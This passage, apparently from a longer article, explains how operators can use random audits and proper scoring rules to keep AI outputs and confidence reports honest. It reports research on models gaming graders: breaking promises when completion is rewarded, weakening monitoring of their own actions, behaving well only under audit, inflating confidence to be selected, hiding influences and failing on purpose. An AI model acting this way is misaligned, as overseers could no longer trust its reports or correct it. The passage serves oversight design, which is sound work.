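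In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

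The models were saved versions from the training of OpenAI's o3, taken from a run that developed its capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

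The late version's honesty depended largely on the grader's apparent preferences. Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader's preferences more often as training went on, while the way they resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed little. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 33 percentage points on average. After training that taught it to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points.

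These results don't show how often released models behave this way, because developers normally add safety training. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. Højmark and colleagues placed the beliefs in training documents partly because a model whose instructions describe a grader may recognise a test and give the answer it predicts the testers want.

Human reviewers also act as graders when developers train models on their verdicts. Reviewers miss some failures, so this training rewards some wrong work that looks right to them. Developers have also reported cases of models trying to avoid or weaken monitoring of their own actions. An operator therefore can't assume that only people game a selection rule, or that a model behaves the same way when it expects nobody to check its work.

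### What can take the place of a fine

The deterrence condition assumes that the producer foresees a loss, cares about it and will bear it. A model has no money to lose, and the run that produced a bad output has usually ended before an audit finds the mistake. A later run may have no record of the penalty. A fine can still influence the company that supplies the model, which may respond with more testing. Changing the model's own behaviour requires retraining or another form of correction, or limits on what the model can do.

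Something like the deterrence condition also applies during reinforcement learning, and it doesn't require the model to fear punishment. Suppose a careless shortcut earns 0.1 more reward than careful work when the grader doesn't notice it, and the grader notices it 5% of the time. The shortcut earns more on average unless getting caught lowers its reward by at least 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. If the penalty is smaller, training will tend to strengthen the shortcut even though the grader sometimes punishes it.

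Retraining may teach the model only where the checks are, as fines can with people. Højmark and colleagues warn that training might change a model's beliefs about what a particular setting rewards without changing its underlying aims. They cite earlier work in which training against bad behaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. An operator should therefore test the retrained model on ordinary work. If the operator selects outputs at random after the model has finished them, nothing in the task can reveal which ones a person will read.

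Correcting a model can take much less auditing than deterring a person. Deterrence requires a reasonable chance of catching each violation, but an operator may need to catch only one example of a model's repeated fault, because a repair can apply to every copy. If about 1% of answers are audited, a fault that occurs in 300 answers has about a 95% chance of appearing in at least one audit. A person planning a single violation would face only about a 1% chance of being caught, which would do little to deter them.

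Withdrawal is faster than retraining and doesn't require understanding the cause. The operator can take the model off one type of task, remove its permission to act without approval, or return to an older version. The operator can restore the permission after enough random audits find no failures, about 300 if the goal is to show a failure rate below 1%. Withdrawal protects users even if the threat of it doesn't change the model's behavior. A model that aims to keep its permissions might behave well only while the audits last, so the operator should continue some of them after restoring the permission.

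Neither remedy can undo an irreversible action, so dangerous types of action still need approval beforehand. The operator should identify these types by what the actions can do, not by how the model or its user describes them.

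## How do random audits keep forecasts honest?

People and AI systems can also game a selection rule when they supply the failure scores. An engineer might rate the risk of a code change, or an AI agent might estimate the chance that its own work is wrong. The operator can encourage accuracy by comparing each score with what reviewers find, then paying or training the supplier according to the result. But if reviewers check only the outputs with high scores, a supplier can avoid being marked down for an inaccurate score by giving a low one.

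### Grading a forecast

A *proper scoring rule* grades forecasts so that stating one's true probability gives the best expected grade. Under a strictly proper rule, every other report does worse on average. A common example is the Brier penalty, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts:

penalty = (r − y)²

Here r is the reported probability of failure, and y is 1 if the output fails and 0 if it is sound. If the true probability is p, the average penalty is

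p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The supplier can't change the last term, so the average penalty is lowest when r = p. If an output has a 30% chance of failure, an honest report of 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.21, while a report of 0.19 has an average penalty of 0.2221. The extra 0.0121 is the square of the difference between 0.19 and 0.3.

Many reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the operator penalized the supplier by the absolute difference between r and y, the average penalty would be 0.42 for an honest report of 0.3 and 0.30 for a report of 0. The supplier would do best to report 0 for every output with less than a 50% chance of failure.

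### How selective review rewards a false score

If reviewers check only outputs with scores of 0.2 or more, the honest report of 0.3 leads to a review and an average penalty of 0.21. A report of 0.19 is not penalized, because nobody finds out whether the output failed. Larger penalties strengthen the incentive to underreport, because they apply only to the honest report.

Auditing a random 2% of the outputs below the cutoff isn't enough by itself to keep forecasts honest. A report of 0.19 would then receive an average penalty of 0.02 × 0.2221 = 0.0044, far less than the 0.21 for an honest report. The operator would have to audit about 95% of these outputs for honest reports to receive the lower average penalty.

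The solution is to divide each penalty by the output's chance of review. Reviewers always check outputs that score 0.2 or more, so those penalties stay the same. Below that cutoff, the penalty for an audited output is multiplied by 50 to offset the 1 in 50 chance of an audit.

| Treatment of scores below 0.2 | Average cost of reporting 0.3 | Average cost of reporting 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0.21 | 0 |
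| 2% audited, ordinary penalty | 0.21 | 0.0044 |
| 2% audited, penalty divided by 2% | 0.21 | 0.2221 |

Honest forecasts now score better by 0.0121, the same margin as if reviewers checked everything. Dividing by the inclusion probability also removes bias from estimates of the failure rate, for the same reason.

A simpler option is to give every output the same chance of a random audit and to grade forecasts only on those audits. An output's score then doesn't affect its chance of being used for grading, so the operator doesn't need to divide by that chance. The operator still uses targeted reviews to catch failures but ignores them when grading.

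### The price of rare audits

Dividing by a small audit probability produces large penalties. If an output scored 0.19 turns out to be a failure in a 2% audit, the penalty is 0.81² / 0.02, or about 33. More frequent audits reduce the maximum penalty but take more of reviewers' time. The table applies different audit rates to the 9,600 lower-scoring answers in the running example.

| Chance of audit | Audits a day | Penalty for an audited failure scored 0.19 | Penalty for an audited failure scored 0 |
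|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96 | 66 | 100 |
| 2% | 192 | 33 | 50 |
| 5% | 480 | 13 | 20 |
| 10% | 960 | 6.6 | 10 |

If an operator capped the penalty at 10 to protect suppliers from bad luck, suppliers would again benefit from hiding the risk. With 2% audits, the average penalty for the report of 0.19 would be only about 0.09.

A supplier that dislikes large losses may also overstate small risks. Suppose an output has a 15% chance of failure. An honest report carries an average penalty of 0.1275, but with a small chance of a penalty of 36. Reporting a 20% chance guarantees a review, which removes the risk of that large penalty and raises the average penalty by only 0.0025, to 0.13. Settling the supplier's account over thousands of outputs would reduce this temptation, because good and bad luck would largely cancel out.

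### Decision markets and full support

Chen, Kash and colleagues solved a more general version of this problem in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. In a decision market, experts forecast what would happen under each possible action, and a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose an action. The decision maker can't grade the forecasts for the other actions, because nobody observes what those actions would have led to.

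*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays experts for improving the forecast of whichever investment it makes. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert claims wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

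Chen and colleagues prove that a strictly proper way of grading such forecasts exists only if the decision rule has *full support*, meaning that every action keeps some chance of selection whatever the experts forecast. If two experts disagree only about an action that the decision maker will never take, any given report has the same expected grade for both. The same report is therefore best for both, and it can't be honest for both because their beliefs differ.

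Full support is also sufficient, because the decision maker can divide any strictly proper score by the probability of the chosen action. As that probability approaches zero, the decision maker's largest possible loss grows without limit, just as the penalty for an audited failure does.

The condition is slightly weaker for a review queue. An AI output is right or wrong whether or not anyone reads it, so every output needs some chance of review, but some can be reviewed with certainty. Chen and colleagues found a narrow exception to full support when there is only one expert, but it allows exemptions only for isolated forecasts, so it doesn't apply to a queue with a cutoff, which exempts a whole range.

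Operators who don't want random audits have two alternatives, each with a drawback. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes grading forecasts of an outcome that the decision maker can observe whichever action it takes. For AI outputs, this could be whether an automated test fails or a user complains. But a supplier graded on how well it predicts complaints has no reason to predict failures that users don't notice.

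Chen and colleagues also analyse the other alternative, asking for a recommendation instead of a probability. An operator could pay a supplier 0.80 for each flagged output that proves to be a failure and charge 0.20 for each that proves sound. Flagging an output with failure probability p then earns p − 0.2 on average, so the supplier gains by flagging exactly the outputs with more than a 20% chance of failure. The flags don't show how many failures remain among the other outputs. Offering these terms to whoever produces the outputs would also be unwise, since they could make mistakes on purpose and get paid for flagging them.

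### When avoiding review is worth something

So far we have assumed that the supplier cares only about its grade, but an engineer who avoids review also saves time. In the example, reporting 0.19 instead of 0.3 raises the supplier's average penalty by 0.0121. If avoiding a review is worth 0.05 in the same units, the supplier gains from the false report. To prevent this, the operator would have to multiply all penalties by more than four. With a multiplier of five, the penalty for one audited failure scored 0.19 would be 164.

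Larger penalties never remove the problem completely. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show that a false report pays whenever

outside gain > multiplier × (distance between report and truth)²

If an output's chance of failure is just above the cutoff, the supplier can avoid review by understating it slightly, and the penalty for such a small lie is close to zero. With a gain of 0.05 and a penalty multiplier of five, the supplier profits from hiding outputs with up to a 30% chance of failure. Raising the multiplier to 500 would lower that limit to 21%.

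An operator can also make the cutoff less sharp by letting the chance of review rise gradually with the score. Slightly understating a risk then lowers the chance of review only slightly. If the chance of review equalled the score, the same gain and multiplier of five would lead the supplier to understate every risk by 0.005. The operator would still need a minimum audit rate for the lowest scores and would send fewer of the riskiest outputs to reviewers.

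Another approach is to cancel the outside gain. Boutilier, a computer scientist, studied experts with a stake in the decision their forecast informs. His compensation rules offset this stake so that the expert cares only about accuracy. A company could do this by crediting engineers for the time each review takes them. It would need to know how much they value that time, because engineers would still benefit from small lies near the cutoff if any of the gain remained.

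### How language models respond

Zhou and colleagues tested whether AI agents exploit such gains. Six agents each made a contribution and stated their confidence, and the two with the highest confidence went forward. The agents gained by attracting attention rather than avoiding it, but the incentive is otherwise the same. When only selection was rewarded, they raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 compared with a neutral request. Of the agents that could gain by crossing the cutoff, 95.8% crossed it. Adding a Brier score cut the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed.

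In another test, the agents could look up the expected payoff of each possible report. With the Brier score alone, 75.3% crossed the cutoff, probably because the lookup showed them that exaggerating raised their expected payoff. When the payoffs also cancelled the gain from selection, only 2.1% crossed it. The scheme audited selected and unselected contributions at random and divided the scores by the audit probability. It worked well partly because Zhou and colleagues set the gain themselves and could cancel it exactly.

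Models also respond to the audit rule. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to rate how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. A checker could test a rating by changing that part and seeing whether the answer changed, but it could run only a few tests. If it tested mainly the parts rated as important, a model could avoid scrutiny by rating every part zero. A bonus for each rating that the checker verified created the opposite incentive, to rate irrelevant parts as important.

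Zhang and colleagues then told five commercial models what each choice would earn. When the audit rule changed, the models switched almost completely between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully. This shows that the models can follow such an incentive when it is explained to them, but not that they would discover it unprompted.

Their remedy reserves part of the checking budget for tests that don't depend on the ratings. This makes honest reporting better than hiding everything, but it doesn't guarantee that honesty is better than every false report. The remedy also relies on repeating each test to reduce the penalty that honest reports incur by chance. An operator can't reduce the penalty this way for a finished AI output, which either failed or didn't, so the operator also needs to divide by the audit probability.

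### Spot checks in peer grading

In some large courses, students mark one another's essays, and teaching assistants have time to check only a few of the marks. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compared two ways of encouraging careful marking. In the simpler one, an assistant marks a random share of the essays, and students earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant on those essays and a fixed reward for the rest. The other, called peer prediction, uses the same spot checks but rewards students on unchecked essays for agreeing with one another.

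Students rewarded for agreeing with each other can agree without reading carefully, even though this scheme seems to use more information. For example, they might all mark by an essay's length or its grammatical mistakes. Suppose careful marking takes effort worth 2 points and raises the expected reward on a checked essay by 20 points. Under the simple scheme, checking 10% of essays is enough, because 0.10 × 20 = 2. Now suppose the other students all mark by length, and a careful student would lose 3 points on each unchecked essay by disagreeing with them. The assistant would then have to check at least 22% of essays.

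Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, the simple scheme never needs more checking than any of the widely applicable peer-prediction schemes they knew of. Its guarantee is also stronger, because each student does best by being honest whatever the others do. They had used such a scheme in a large class for three years and judged it effective. An operator that pays several vendors to score the same outputs should likewise compare each vendor's scores with a careful reviewer's, instead of rewarding vendors for agreeing with each other.

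Gao and colleagues gave every mark the same chance of a check. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, found that checking some marks more often than others can save work without encouraging dishonesty. In one example, 80% of assignments are good, and students and teaching assistants judge them correctly 90% of the time. A student who calls everything good without reading it agrees with the assistant 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a careful student. Because this gap is so small, equal checking requires an assistant to mark half of the assignments.

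Zarkoob and colleagues instead check about 10% of "good" marks and 29% of "bad" ones. Students earn a reward only when an assistant checks their mark and agrees with it, so a student who calls everything good now has fewer chances to earn one. With three students per assignment, the assistants' workload falls from 50% to 18% of assignments. A selection rule can therefore depend on what people report, as long as the rewards account for this.

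### Training models to report honest confidence

Developers can build a proper scoring rule into a model's training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence along with each answer. The reward was

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance s of being right and the model states that chance honestly, the average reward is s − s(1 − s) = s². The model therefore earns most by giving its best answer and being honest about it.

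On questions that required combining facts from several passages, this training gave a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the calibration error rose to 0.21, still lower than the 0.46 after ordinary training. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses while it reasons.

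The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can earn a perfect score by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that a small model trained this way got almost every question wrong. Doubling the penalty in the combined reward makes deliberate failure pay whenever the chance of a right answer is below 50%. In one set of questions, where some lacked the passages needed to answer them, doubling the penalty lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty, and by the largest proportion on the hardest questions:

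| Difficulty | Reward for correct answers only | With Brier penalty | With doubled Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

The doubled penalty caused almost total failure on one set of mathematics problems but made little difference on another.

Damani et al. and Tan et al. compared every training answer with a known correct one. An operator that trains a model on real work has verdicts only for reviewed outputs, so it must decide how to reward the others. If it uses only the Brier penalty and doesn't penalize unreviewed outputs, the model can increase its reward by understating risk to avoid review. If it uses the combined reward and gives unreviewed outputs zero, the model can increase its reward by overstating risk to attract review. For example, an output with a 5% chance of failure would receive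 zero if an honest score left it unreviewed, but an average of 0.88 if the model reported a 20% risk and the output was reviewed.

Random audits with divided rewards correct both distortions on average, but a model in training learns from individual rewards, which vary widely. When 2% of outputs are audited, reporting 0.19 instead of 0.3 has an average disadvantage of 0.0121, but the variation is so large that this would become clear only after about 180,000 outputs. The larger disadvantage of reporting 0 instead of 0.3 would become clear after about 7,400. It is probably better to train the model's confidence on tasks with known answers, then use random audits to check whether it stays calibrated on real work.

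### Telling dishonest scores from mistaken ones

Random audits can show that failure scores are too low, but not why. Suppose outputs with a score of 5% fail 20% of the time. The supplier of the scores may believe the 5%, or it may believe 20% and report 5% to avoid review. The first explanation is plausible because language models are often overconfident even when they have no incentive to understate the risk. In either case, the supplier faces no penalty unless the operator imposes one.

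The remedy depends on why the supplier's scores are too low. If the supplier is mistaken, the operator can recalibrate by treating every 5% as 20%. Under a Brier penalty, this supplier would lose an extra 0.0225 per output on average, which it could avoid only by learning to forecast better. A dishonest supplier could respond to recalibration by reporting even lower scores, so the operator has to change the supplier's incentives.

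Zhou and colleagues separated the two causes by holding each agent's answer and evidence fixed and asking for its confidence with and without a reward for selection. An operator could run a similar test by announcing a different cutoff for a random half of the outputs. An agent reporting dishonestly would shift its scores with the cutoff, while one reporting honestly would not, even if its scores were wrong.

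Reviewers' mistakes can also give the supplier a reason to report scores that are too low. If reviewers recognise only 60% of failures, an output with a 30% chance of failure receives a bad verdict 18% of the time. The supplier then minimises its average penalty by reporting 0.18, which is below the cutoff of 0.2. To allow for this, the operator could lower the cutoff to 0.12 or use its most careful reviewers for the audits that determine grades.
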